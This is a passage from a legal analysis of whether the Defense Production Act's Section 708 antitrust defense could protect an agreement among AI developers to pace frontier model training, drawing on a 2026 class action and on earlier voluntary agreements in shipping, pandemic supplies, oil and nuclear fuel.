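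At one stage the law exempted only agreements on military equipment that the Defense Department bought. Congress removed that restriction in 1969, but in 1975 it narrowed the protection by replacing the immunity with a defense. A request from the President was no longer enough, and a company had to show that it had acted in good faith, had "fully complied" with the section and its rules, and had followed the terms of the agreement.

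The Senate report on the 1975 amendments explains the change as an attempt to balance the interests in competition and national defense. It says companies needed some protection when they made or carried out these agreements. But it treats any exemption from antitrust law as extraordinary, and says immunity "should never be granted except in language that limits and narrows" it. A court choosing between a broad and a narrow reading of the defense could cite that sentence for the narrow one.

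In 1991 Congress decided it had made the defense too hard to use. The House report, as quoted by Toto and colleagues, called the duty to prove good faith "unique, vague and unreasonably difficult". Congress replaced that requirement with the present exception for unlawful purposes, which moved the burden of proof from the defendant to its opponent. It also extended the defense to plans of action and added the defense against contract claims.

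Toto and colleagues conclude that the defense has been stronger since 1991. They are right about good faith, but the amendments also added conditions. The 1975 wording, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, did not mention active supervision or require the government to have initiated the agreement. A company today has to prove that federal officials did both, whereas in 1976 it had to prove its own good faith. The old test may have been easier for a careful company whose government sponsor was inattentive.

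One small change does favor defendants: the present text requires a company to have "complied" and no longer includes the word "fully". A developer that lost the minutes of one meeting could argue that Congress no longer requires perfect compliance. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs* shows that no later amendment, including those of 2009, changed subsection (j).

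### Whether holding back counts as an action

Another 1991 change could matter a good deal for pacing agreements. The 1950 and 1975 versions of the defense covered omissions as well as acts, while the current version covers "any action taken to develop or carry out" an agreement. A developer complies with a compute cap by not training a larger model, and a plaintiff could argue that this is an omission, which Congress removed from the defense.

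The argument has some support in the rest of the Act. Section 707 protects companies for "any act or failure to act" that results from obeying an order, so Congress knew how to cover inaction when it wanted to. However, the complaint stated in the House report was about good faith, and nothing Toto and colleagues quote from the report suggests that Congress also meant to expose companies to liability for not acting.

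Subsection (h)(9) gives developers a good argument that the defense covers omissions as well as actions. When the government ends an agreement, that provision withdraws protection from any later "act or omission", which would make little sense if omissions were never protected. Developers could also argue that a Section 1 case challenges the agreement to hold back, and that making an agreement is an action. An antitrust lawyer might expect most judges to accept this, but still warn a developer that it could owe treble damages if a judge did not.

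Careful drafting would reduce the risk. FEMA's 2020 draft agreement on medical supplies applied the defense to "any act or omission to act" necessary to carry it out. An agency cannot extend a statute's protection by contract, but a pacing agreement could turn the cap into a series of actions. Each developer might file a training plan with the sponsor, obtain a written decision on it, and follow that decision.

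According to a 2026 legal primer on Mondaq, no published decisions clarify the protection that a Section 708 agreement gives. The primer also found no reports of an Attorney General rejecting an agency's proposed agreement, probably because the agencies work out their differences before the final decision. The first developers to rely on the defense against a serious lawsuit would bear the legal costs of establishing what it covers.

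Mondaq advises companies not to coordinate in reliance on Section 708 until the government has approved an agreement that includes them. This is more cautious than the statute, which also protects drafting an agreement, but it is sensible for companies tempted to start early.

### Claims that the defense does not reach

#### Conduct before joining or after leaving

The defense covers particular actions, so joining an agreement doesn't protect a company for what it did earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA's 2020 draft denied the defense for anything a company did before it joined or after it withdrew. The draft also limited the defense to acts that the committee's chair or another designated FEMA official oversaw and approved.

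If three developers privately agree in January to delay their next models, and a sponsor brings them into an approved agreement in June, the approval gives them no defense for the five months in between. It may even make a lawsuit easier, because customers could learn from the public notices and transcripts whom to sue and where to look for earlier contacts.

A developer that leaves the agreement can still go slowly for its own reasons, but a plaintiff may claim that it is still following the agreement. The developer would want a record, made at the time, of why it would have chosen the slower schedule on its own.

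#### State consumer protection claims

Plaintiffs who sue over an antitrust conspiracy often add claims under state consumer protection laws, which generally prohibit fraud, deception and unfair business practices. They may also claim unjust enrichment, arguing that the defendant should return money it has no right to keep. Section 708 covers these claims only if the state laws behind them are "similar" to antitrust laws.

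The Congressional Research Service thinks consumer protection claims probably fall outside the defense. The Act's definition of antitrust laws includes the FTC statute's ban on unfair methods of competition but not its ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices, the federal counterpart of state consumer protection law. If Congress left out the federal version, it is hard to see why the state versions should count as similar to antitrust laws. The risk is real, since a federal court allowed both antitrust and consumer protection claims to go ahead against generic drug makers over alleged price fixing.

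Toto and colleagues argue instead that the defense should cover any claim that substitutes for an antitrust claim, because otherwise plaintiffs could defeat the statute's purpose by relabeling their claims. They cite a case about the drug Aggrenox, in which a federal judge criticized plaintiffs for combining state-law claims to avoid an obstacle in antitrust law. They also argue that federal law overrides state claims that interfere with the Defense Production Act, and they want the Antitrust Division to commit to supporting that position in court.

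The better answer probably depends on what the plaintiff says the company did wrong. If a subscriber complains that developers acted unfairly by agreeing to a compute cap, the claim is in substance an antitrust claim, and Toto and colleagues' argument is strong. If the subscriber complains that a developer advertised that a much better model would arrive within months, knowing that the cap made this impossible, the complaint is about deception. The cap didn't require the developer to mislead anybody, so Section 708 should not excuse the deception. Congress could settle the matter by extending the defense to consumer protection claims, an option that the Congressional Research Service raises.

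#### Competition law abroad

Subsection (j) covers federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It doesn't mention foreign law, and Congress could not in any case bind a foreign court or regulator. This is a serious gap for frontier developers because they sell the same models in many countries.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition within the EU. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development", which fairly describes a compute cap. The European Commission can fine a company up to ten percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and it can act against agreements made elsewhere if companies carry them out in the EU or they have substantial effects there.

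Developers could claim the exception in Article 101(3), which allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. They could not easily argue that the American government compelled them to act, because that defense requires a law that left them no choice, and participation under Section 708 is voluntary. Unless European regulators had agreed to the arrangement beforehand, they could still fine developers for a pacing agreement that was fully protected in the United States.

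#### Product liability

Section 708 also does not protect a developer from liability when its product harms someone. Suppose several developers adopt a common safety test under an approved agreement, and a model that passes the test later deletes a hospital's records. The hospital's claim would be for negligence or a defective product, not an antitrust violation. The developer could cite the shared test as evidence that it took reasonable care, as companies often do with industry standards, but a court could decide that the whole industry's test was too weak.

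An agreement could even help the hospital, because if the developers had discussed that weakness at a meeting, their records might show that they knew about it. That isn't a reason to avoid the meeting, since a developer that learns of a flaw can repair it. But a developer that wants protection from claims over accidents will need another source for it.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

The class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google shows what the defense would and wouldn't do. Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed it on September 18, 2026, in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paid subscribers to those services nationwide. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

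The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement to Amodei's essay on September 12, the day he published it. The plaintiffs say the coordination began earlier. They cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as the Associated Press reports. They argue that an agreement among developers to progress more slowly than they would under competition makes a paid subscription less valuable.

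The July statement suggests a motive for acting together, since its signatories thought that no company could risk slowing down alone. But its value as evidence is limited because the signatories were calling on the government to support a global effort, and antitrust law generally leaves rivals free to petition the government together.

The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI regulation. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds requests for antitrust exemptions to that list.

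The reported disputes so far have been procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and asked for arbitration, in which a private decision-maker would resolve the dispute. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the plaintiffs opposed this on October 27. By November 16 the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision leaves open whether any of the four agreed to anything.

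#### Why Section 708 does not help the defendants

The four companies cannot use Section 708 to defend what they did in September. The plaintiffs accuse them of a private agreement, and the defense requires one that the government initiated. The companies weren't developing a voluntary agreement under the section, because no sponsor had called them together, and they weren't carrying one out, because no official had approved or supervised one. Good intentions would not make the defense available, even if a jury were convinced that the slowdown saved lives.

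In his essay, Amodei wrote that the government would not need to take part in the companies' talks, only to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. Section 708 contains no such waiver. It protects the companies' conversations only if a federal official chairs them.

If the Commerce Department sponsored an agreement next spring, the companies could raise the defense only for what they did under it from then on. The plaintiffs could still pursue their claims over the months from September until then, but they would have to prove an unlawful agreement in that period.

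#### If an agreement had been in force

Now suppose that Commerce sponsored an agreement in summer 2026, the Attorney General approved it, and an approved plan of action capped training compute for a year. The four developers joined, and the same subscribers sued in September.

The companies would lose the best argument they have in the real case, which is that they never agreed to anything. The plaintiffs could attach the signed agreement to their complaint instead of inferring a deal from an essay and some social media posts, and the defendants would have to rely on subsection (j).

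Much of the defense would then be easy to prove. The Federal Register would contain the necessity finding, the plan would specify the cap, and the sponsor's files would show how closely it had supervised the companies. The plaintiffs might look for a meeting without a federal employee, or for a private promise, not mentioned in the plan, to delay a product. They might also argue that a developer had used the cap as cover for a decision to protect its profits. If they found no evidence of these things, the companies should win on the antitrust claims, including those under state law.

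Section 708 would probably not cover the public statements of September 12, because an executive's essay in favor of slowing down isn't an action to carry out a compute cap. Such an essay would rarely need the defense, since advocacy alone doesn't restrain trade. But if the essay proposed a lower cap than the approved one and the rivals' replies amounted to acceptance, the companies would have made a new agreement outside the plan and, as now, would have no Section 708 defense for it.

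The plaintiffs would also lose some of their moral case. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies, but an agreement with public notices and a federal chair would not be private. Subscribers could still bring claims under consumer protection law, where the companies' protection is uncertain, and European customers could complain to EU regulators.

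## Agreements held ready for emergencies in shipping and medical supply

The government used Section 708 to settle in advance what competing companies would do in an emergency long before anyone proposed using it for AI. The Maritime Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, runs two agreements that commit merchant ships to the military in wartime. FEMA set up a similar agreement for medical supplies in 2020, but started only after the pandemic had begun. Officials think fairly well of the shipping agreements and poorly of FEMA's, and timing explains much of the difference.

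### The tanker agreement

The Voluntary Tanker Agreement gives the military a claim on commercial ships that carry refined fuel, because the government's own tankers may not be enough for a large war overseas. The current agreement, published in the Maritime Administration's *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program* (2022), lasts five years from November 7, 2022.

Any operator of tankers above 20,000 deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry) may apply to join the agreement, and operators of smaller tankers may join if the government finds their ships useful. Most participants must supply tankers in proportion to their share of the participants' combined tonnage, so an operator that controls a fifth of that tonnage must supply about a fifth of what the military needs. Operators that receive federal payments under the Tanker Security Program must instead enroll in the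 agreement every tanker they have in that program.

Participants also agree to make tankers available to each other when the Maritime Administration asks. This keeps their contributions proportionate, so that no operator has far more trouble than its rivals in serving ordinary customers. This part of the agreement most needs an antitrust defense, because competitors who pooled their ships and divided up a customer's orders would otherwise run a serious legal risk.

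The agreement stays dormant until the commander of US Transportation Command, the military's transport headquarters, finds a "tanker capacity emergency" and the Secretary of Defense approves activation. Such an emergency exists when neither the commercial charter market nor other voluntary arrangements can supply the tankers that US forces need overseas. Transportation Command then consults a committee of officials, operators and maritime labor about which ships suit the task, and may call up only some of those ships.

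The military pays the prevailing market rate at the time a ship is due to load, and Transportation Command's contracting officer determines that rate. Operators do not agree on a price among themselves, and the committee may not negotiate contracts with the government.

In return, participants get priority for the Defense Department's peacetime cargoes. Four commenters on a draft of the agreement had asked for such incentives, which the dry cargo agreement already offered, and the Maritime Administration agreed.

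Standby agreements have been hard to keep in force. In July 2007 the Maritime Administration's *Revisions to the Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2007) proposed replacing a text from 1983. The agency published the new version in September 2008 as the *Final Text of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2008), and it expired in 2013. The agency proposed a successor in November 2019, held a hearing in August 2020 and completed the agreement in November 2022. For about nine years, tanker operators had no current agreement on which to base an antitrust defense.

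The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, however, wrote in its June 2025 report *Defense Production Act* that the Transportation Department had renewed both shipping agreements every five years. The Maritime Administration's account is probably more reliable, because the agency was admitting that its own agreement had expired.

### The sealift agreement

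The Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which dates from 1997, covers dry cargo and the containers, trailers and port facilities needed to move it. The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024) extends the agreement to October 1, 2029.

When the military needs more ships than it has, Transportation Command first asks all carriers, including those outside the agreement, to volunteer. If too few do, it can activate Stage I and call up capacity that participants promised in contracts negotiated beforehand. Stage II adds capacity on the same basis. The Secretary of Defense must approve each stage.

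Stage III applies when the first two stages fall short and other shipping is unavailable. The Secretary of Defense asks the Secretary of Transportation to allocate ships under Title I of the Defense Production Act, and the military may then use everything the participants have committed. The last stage of this voluntary agreement therefore depends on the government's power to compel, which lapses on December 11 unless Congress renews it, although a separate maritime law allows the government to requisition ships.

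A carrier that wants the Defense Department's peacetime business must commit at least half of its US-flag capacity to Stage III. Part of that capacity can also count toward Stages I and II, for which the department sets a minimum every year. A carrier that offers more than the minimum may get extra consideration when the department awards peacetime cargo. Each carrier negotiates its wartime rates with Transportation Command in its own contract.

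Most participants can leave on thirty days' notice. But carriers that choose to accept payments under the Maritime Security Program, which subsidizes militarily useful ships, must join and cannot withdraw during the original term of their subsidy agreement.

The agreement also allows cooperation between carriers whose ships the military has called up. Suppose activation takes two ships off a carrier's route to Asia, and a rival has spare room on the same route. Under a "carrier coordination agreement", the two carriers can charter space to each other, share containers and terminals, and coordinate sailings. To get the Section 708 defense, they need the Maritime Administration's certification and the Attorney General's necessity finding for that particular arrangement. They can seek both in peacetime, but may use the arrangement only after the government has activated a stage or asked for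 volunteers.

AI developers could borrow this design by getting advance approval for an agreement to lend one another computing power and security engineers if a swarm of AI agents got loose. The agreement would stay inactive until the sponsor declared an emergency. Approval would still take months, but it would be complete before an attack.

### Experience with the shipping agreements

Neither shipping agreement specifies how many companies take part. The Maritime Administration is supposed to publish lists of participants, annually for tankers and periodically for dry cargo. A commenter asked whether the tanker committee needed a minimum number of operators before it could meet. The Maritime Administration set no minimum and answered only that the committee would convene as soon as practicable.

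The government appears never to have activated either agreement. GAO's review of fiscal years 2018 to 2024 mentions no activation. Transportation officials told GAO that the agreements had been useful because they regularly brought industry and the military together to plan for a mass mobilization. This is evidence that the agreements help with planning, but nobody yet knows how well rival carriers would share ships in a war, or whether their antitrust defense would succeed in a lawsuit afterward.

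The agreements are more informative about how agencies apply Section 708 in practice. The Maritime Administrator made the presidential finding for both, and the Justice Department let them take effect. The sponsor of an AI agreement could cite this practice as evidence that the President may delegate the finding, though a court might not defer to the practice. Both agreements follow FEMA's 1981 rules, even though FEMA runs neither agreement. That supports the view that the Commerce Department would have to use those rules unless it wrote its own.

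The renewal of the sealift agreement shows how a small government mistake might put an agreement's antitrust protection in doubt. The previous term ended on October 1, 2024. According to the Maritime Administration, the head of the Antitrust Division made the necessity finding on September 26, but the Justice Department did not publish it until October 2. The Maritime Administration's own notice came out on October 18. The U.S. Code appears to require officials to make and publish both the certification and the finding before the expiry date, so a plaintiff could argue that the agreement had lapsed. The carriers, who could not have prevented the problem, would have good replies, including that the new text took effect as a new agreement once the finding was published.

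The tanker agreement applies the antitrust defense to omissions as well as actions, while the 2024 sealift text and the final version of FEMA's pandemic agreement refer only to actions. Developers negotiating a compute cap should ask for the tanker wording, which would at least record that the government believed the defense covered refraining from action.

### FEMA's pandemic agreement

On March 27, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13911, which delegated his Defense Production Act powers for the COVID-19 response to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and of Homeland Security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order presented voluntary agreements as a way for businesses to cooperate more in producing and distributing medical supplies. Homeland Security passed its authority to FEMA's administrator on April 1.

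Health officials told GAO that more than ten companies with priority orders from the government were trying to buy the same fabric for respirator masks at the same time. Because all of them had priority, their orders did little to settle who should get the fabric first. A voluntary agreement could have let the companies and the government decide that together.

FEMA published a draft on May 19 and held a public meeting two days later. Its administrator, Pete Gaynor, told the meeting that the agreement would give companies room to look for bottlenecks and find additional production. AdvaMed, a trade association of medical device makers, asked FEMA to include it as a party. A FEMA spokesperson said the agency would invite relevant organizations, MedTech Dive reported. FEMA received 34 public comments before it published the final text in August, according to its *Voluntary Agreement Under Section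 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The Department of Justice announced the Attorney General's necessity finding the same day.

#### The committee and its plans

The agreement set up a committee chaired by a senior FEMA executive. Its members were officials from FEMA, the health department, the Justice Department and other agencies, plus the companies and organizations that FEMA invited. The chair could also bring in outside experts, who did not become members. In a fact sheet, FEMA said it wanted organizations with "significant national capability and capacity". FEMA promised to announce each company that joined or left and to publish an annual list, but the agreement set no target for how many would join.

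Joining allowed a company to do little beyond taking part in the committee's planning. The agreement left specific obligations to plans of action, each with its own subcommittee. FEMA would select each plan's participants from the relevant part of the industry, and a company had to sign a separate agreement before it could act under a plan.

The agreement listed twelve permitted aims for these plans. Companies could help project demand, compare requirements to avoid competing for the same supplies, make better use of limited production lines, and send goods to the places FEMA identified as most in need. The last aim covered any other activity that FEMA directed as necessary to deal with the pandemic's threat to the national defense. FEMA had final authority over what companies did under the agreement.

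#### From the executive order to the first plan

The first plan of action, on protective equipment such as masks and gloves, appeared in the Federal Register on December 8, 2020, about eight and a half months after the executive order.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | President signs Executive Order 13911 | 0 |
| May 12 | FEMA announces a public meeting on the agreement | 46 |
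| May 21 | FEMA holds the meeting | 55 |
| August 17 | FEMA publishes the agreement and the Justice Department its finding | 143 |
| October 13 | Committee holds its first meeting to carry out the agreement | 200 |
| December 8 | FEMA publishes the first plan of action | 256 |

FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the agreement came too late to have a meaningful impact and duplicated other efforts. The response to the fabric shortage seems to be an example of this duplication, since federal agencies had begun meeting in the spring of 2020 to discuss how their priority orders affected suppliers, months before the committee first met.

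FEMA officials attributed the delay partly to the waiting periods in the statute, and in November 2024 the agency asked Congress for more flexibility in emergencies. But the waiting periods accounted for only a small part of the delay. Because FEMA already had its rules from 1981, they came to seventeen days out of 256, and removing them would have brought the first plan forward to late November.

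FEMA took much longer to turn the draft into an agreement and the agreement into a plan. The final text came almost three months after the public meeting, and the first plan came 113 days after that. Companies could not act under the agreement until FEMA had activated a plan, so the approval in August had no immediate practical effect. A sponsor that needed to move faster could draft the first plan while the Attorney General reviewed the agreement, and have it ready for the participants' first meeting.

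Amodei warned of a more dangerous swarm within six to twelve months. An AI agreement that took 256 days, as FEMA's did, would use up most of that time. FEMA also had advantages that an AI sponsor might lack, including a threat that nobody in government could ignore and supplies that officials could count.

#### Later plans and expiry

FEMA kept adding plans to the agreement. A May 2021 notice in the Federal Register covered further plans, and the Department of Justice published a necessity finding for another that October. The following February, FEMA (2022) released a plan to coordinate the transport of healthcare supplies. The committee was still working that spring, when the Federal Register's *Meetings To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement* (2022) announced further meetings.

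According to the Federal Register, the agreement was due to expire on August 17, 2025, unless officials extended it. It is unclear whether they did, but what FEMA staff had told GAO suggests little enthusiasm for an extension. The criticism is hard to dismiss because some of it came from people who ran the agreement. It may be slightly harsh, though, because the text covered any pandemic and FEMA could have activated it much faster for a second one.

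Of the agencies GAO reviewed, only FEMA set up a new voluntary agreement between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. Five others told GAO they had other ways to coordinate with industry or were still considering how best to use such agreements. GAO made one formal recommendation, about financial incentives under Title III.

GAO did not assess whether any of the three agreements had harmed competition. The antitrust agencies' published findings do not show this either, because officials make them before the companies act. The sponsors' annual reports to Congress might contain more evidence, but they can arrive late. FEMA's *Defense Production Act Voluntary Agreement Report to Congress* (2021), which covers 2020, is dated August 10, 2021.

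### More ships and masks, not fewer

The three agreements share the narrow purpose of getting more of something to the people who need it in an emergency. None calls for companies to produce less or to delay a better product. They come closest when they divert ships from commercial customers, since a tanker carrying fuel for the Navy can't carry it for an airline. The Maritime Administration must check whether the promised tonnage would seriously harm commercial service and, if so, alert Transportation Command.

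An AI agreement on emergency response would fit this pattern well. Developers would supply engineers, computing power or information about a flaw, much as carriers supply ships. A compute cap is harder to compare because it would withhold capacity from everyone, and the government would gain only a lower risk, if the cap worked. Section 708 does not require an agreement to increase supply, so this difference would not make a cap unlawful. But its supporters could not cite the shipping or pandemic agreements as examples of the same kind of agreement.

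### Limits on prices and sensitive data

All three agreements keep rivals from setting prices together. The shipping committees may not negotiate contracts, and the government negotiates rates with each operator. FEMA also barred its committee from negotiating contracts, and none of the twelve permitted aims mentions prices. Its subcommittees could discuss how to use existing and potential contracts, but only to align them with the wider effort to make and distribute supplies.

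FEMA's agreement has the most detailed rules on data. Companies would generally send competitively sensitive information to FEMA, not to each other, and FEMA would combine the figures and remove the names before passing them on. If companies needed to share data directly, FEMA would supervise them closely and require safeguards, such as barriers between the staff who saw a rival's figures and their colleagues. The Justice Department and the FTC could review any proposed exchange and warn the committee of any problem. The 2022 tanker agreement repeats the main rule almost word for word, so a future sponsor would probably start from it.

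The same approach could work for the results of AI safety tests, but it would conceal less if only a few developers took part. The total output of thirty mask makers reveals little about any one of them. But if four developers each test one model and the sponsor announces that one failed, each developer that passed knows the failed model belongs to one of three rivals, and the developer that failed knows all its rivals passed.

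FEMA also asked companies that left a plan to delete the sensitive information they had received, except where they had to keep it as a record. This exception is wide because of the five-year record-keeping rule. Deletion would also protect AI developers less than mask makers. A rival's delivery schedule is soon out of date, but an engineer who has learned how a competitor trains its models will remember those methods after deleting the file.

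## Agreements that coordinate production in oil, nuclear fuel and munitions

The shipping and medical agreements prepare companies for an emergency, but Section 708 has also let competitors plan an industry's supply together, sometimes over years. A pacing agreement would probably be more like these supply agreements, because AI developers would be coordinating their ordinary business instead of waiting for an attack. Oil companies planned supply together in the 1950s, nuclear fuel companies began doing so in 2025, and the Pentagon wants munitions makers to do the same.

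### Weapons and oil in the 1950s

The early agreements that Toto and colleagues mention, among makers of tanks, artillery shells and trucks, supported production for the Korean War. Small manufacturers could also form production pools, in which several of them bid together for a defense contract that none could fill alone. Suppose four machine shops can each make one part of a gun mount. If they agree on a joint bid, a prosecutor might call it bid rigging, but none of them could bid without the pool. Federal purchasing rules still recognize such pools if the Small Business Administration or an official acting under Section 708 approves their agreements.

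The best-known early agreement concerned oil. In the spring of 1951, Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP. In June, the American government approved a voluntary agreement on supplying petroleum to friendly foreign countries, and nineteen American oil companies took part. By the end of July, Anglo-Iranian's refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world, had stopped work.

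A committee of these companies collected figures on stocks, refining and tankers, and proposed plans to the Petroleum Administration for Defense, an emergency agency in the Interior Department. Once officials approved a plan, the companies could swap cargoes, share facilities and send tankers where they were most needed. For example, a company with spare crude oil in Kuwait could supply a rival's refinery in Europe and receive oil from the Caribbean in return. Output in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq rose quickly, and the shortage had largely passed by mid-1952.

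The companies relied on the agreement again in 1956. Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in July, and in August officials approved a plan of action with a new Middle East Emergency Committee of fifteen companies. But when the canal closed in November, President Eisenhower kept the committee idle for most of the month. He wanted Britain and France to withdraw their troops from Egypt, and their need for oil gave him leverage. After he let the committee act, the companies sent American oil across the Atlantic and Middle Eastern oil around Africa. By spring, Europe had recovered most of its lost supply.

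Eisenhower's delay might worry AI developers. The companies had an approved plan and the shortage was real, but they still had to wait because the President wanted something else from two foreign governments.

#### What troubled the Justice Department

In 1950 the Justice Department had told federal agencies how to run industry committees safely. A full-time government official should chair the meetings, the government should set the agenda and keep full minutes, and the companies should only give advice. The oil committees did not fit this model well. An executive of Standard Oil (New Jersey), later Exxon, chaired both, and the companies supplied the data and worked out the plans.

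The department had another reason for distrust. In April 1953 it sued Standard Oil and four other American companies, alleging that they belonged to a worldwide oil cartel that had fixed prices and divided markets. All five had foreign businesses of the kind the petroleum agreement covered, so the government was inviting companies to coordinate their foreign supplies while suing them for alleged collusion.

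In January 1957, during the Suez emergency, a Standard Oil affiliate raised the price it paid for crude oil, and other companies soon followed. A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies for price fixing in 1958. The judge acquitted all of them in 1960, finding that the evidence raised no more than suspicion. The acquittal makes it hard to blame the emergency committee for the price rise. But the supply agreement did not protect the companies from being charged with price fixing, and they spent almost two years under indictment.

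#### The reform of 1975 and the separate law for oil

The 1975 reform replaced the old immunity with a defense and wrote much of the Justice Department's 1950 advice into law, including the rules on who chairs drafting meetings and how officials record them. Congress had access to the history of the oil agreements because a Senate subcommittee led by Frank Church had published many of the government's records on the 1950s agreements and reported on them in January 1975.

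The more immediate cause was probably the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The United States and other oil-importing countries responded by founding the International Energy Agency, whose members promised to share oil in a crisis. Governments could not share it without help from the oil companies, which owned or chartered the tankers and knew where the oil was. Congress had to decide how far to protect the companies from antitrust law if they worked together again.

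Congress passed a separate statute for international oil emergencies within days of the 1975 reform of Section 708. Section 252 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act covers voluntary agreements that carry out the International Energy Agency's arrangements for allocating oil and sharing information. It has its own procedures and antitrust defense, and companies carrying out those arrangements must use it instead of Section 708. Congress could also pass a statute for AI that specifies whether developers may agree to slow down. Under Section 708, developers have to base their case on general wording.

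### The nuclear fuel consortium

President Trump's order of May 23, 2025, directed the Energy Department to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear energy companies, and the department treats that order as the presidential finding. The reason, according to the department's consortium web page (Department of Energy, 2025), is that the country lacks enough domestic nuclear fuel to meet projected demand.

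The shortage is clearest in enrichment, the step that raises the share of uranium atoms a reactor can split. According to Power Magazine's *DOE Issues $2.7B Orders to Scale Domestic Nuclear LEU and HALEU Enrichment*, foreign suppliers provided roughly 80 percent of the enrichment that American utilities bought in 2024. The United States has one large commercial enrichment plant, in New Mexico, which can meet about a third of American reactors' needs. A ban on Russian enriched uranium takes full effect in 2028.

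Enrichment is only one step in producing nuclear fuel. A miner may hesitate to expand until it knows that someone will convert and enrich its uranium, while the enricher waits for long-term orders from utilities. This is a decent argument for letting the whole industry plan together, and it does not depend on a weeks-long emergency.

#### From the order to an agreement

| Date | Step | Days since the order |
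|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2025 | President signs Executive Order 14302 | 0 |
| August 25, 2025 | Energy Department publishes its rules | 94 |
| October 23, 2025 | Department holds the public drafting meeting | 153 |
| November 17, 2025 | Department publishes the draft agreement | 178 |
| December 19, 2025 | Justice Department publishes its first necessity finding | 210 |
| April 23, 2026 | Justice Department publishes findings on the revised agreement and its plans of action | 335 |
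| July 6, 2026 | Federal Register publishes the approved agreement | 409 |

The plans of action thus took eleven months, compared with about eight and a half for FEMA's first pandemic plan. FEMA already had rules in place, while the Energy Department had to write its own first, but that took only about three months. The department then won the Antitrust Division's approval for an agreement in December and revised it before any plan was approved. The sponsor of an AI agreement could similarly lose several months if it revised the agreement's structure.

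The public had one week to comment on the draft. The drafting meeting took place at the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association in Washington, according to a notice from the Department of Energy (2025). People could also follow it online. Section 708 does not prohibit meeting there, but a sponsor that wanted to look independent of AI developers should probably not hold its first public meeting at their lobby group.

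Most of the Defense Production Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025), a law firm alert. The department still went ahead with the draft in November because Section 708 is permanent, even though the Act's definition of national defense had presumably lapsed too. This is mildly reassuring for an AI sponsor facing another lapse in December 2026, but it doesn't prove that a court would agree with the department.

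#### Members and terms

Membership is free and open to any American company that works in the nuclear fuel cycle or uses the fuel, even if its ultimate owner is foreign. A company must explain what it does and why it wants to join, and the department's Office of Nuclear Energy must approve its membership. By April 2026 the consortium had representatives from more than 90 companies.

Advisor Perspectives' *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance* names some of the signatories, including the uranium producer Cameco, the enrichment company Centrus, the reactor developers Oklo and NuScale, and utilities such as Constellation and Vistra. The consortium therefore includes both buyers and sellers, and a utility has good reason to object if its suppliers propose something that would make fuel scarcer.

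According to Haynes Boone's summary, the November draft required members to attend at least 75 percent of scheduled meetings, serve on at least one committee and deliver on time what they had offered in a statement of their capabilities. The department could suspend or remove a company that did not take part, after notice and a chance to appeal. It also kept the final decision on plans of action and how to carry them out. The spring revision may have changed these terms.

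A company could withdraw on fifteen days' written notice. It might not have to wait that long, because the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations let a participant leave "upon written notice" and override any inconsistent term in an agreement. This uncertainty would matter more to AI developers, because a developer that wanted to leave a compute cap after a company outside the agreement had pulled ahead would not want to spend two weeks disputing the notice period.

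The draft handled competitors' data much as FEMA's pandemic agreement did, with close supervision and limits on direct exchanges between companies. A steering committee would include industry members and officials from the Energy Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Justice Department and the FTC, according to *DOE releases draft agreement for nuclear fuel cycle consortium* (Rorie, 2025). The antitrust agencies would thus help run the consortium as well as monitor it. They could catch a problem early, but they might also find it harder to criticize a plan they had helped to shape.

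#### Committees and plans of action

Every member signs the same agreement, and the plans of action set out the commitments. The Department of Energy (2025) said in answers to companies' questions that each group would develop its own plan with guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. A utility could therefore join without knowing exactly what it would have to do.

The original design had seven committees, one for each stage from mining to end users (Department of Energy slides, 2025). The 2026 revision merged these into three and added industry-wide subjects such as workforce development and finance.

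Some of these additions deserve careful supervision. Companies that compete for the same engineers may reasonably design a training program together, but agreeing on what to pay the graduates would be wage fixing. A discussion of finance could also turn to the price a new plant needs to charge. Whether the antitrust defense covered such a discussion would depend on the wording of the plan, since the published necessity findings list subjects but no limits on discussing them.

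#### The necessity findings

Gail Slater headed the Antitrust Division when it made its first finding on December 12, 2025. Assefi had replaced her by the April findings, but the changes in leadership and design don't seem to have caused any difficulty.

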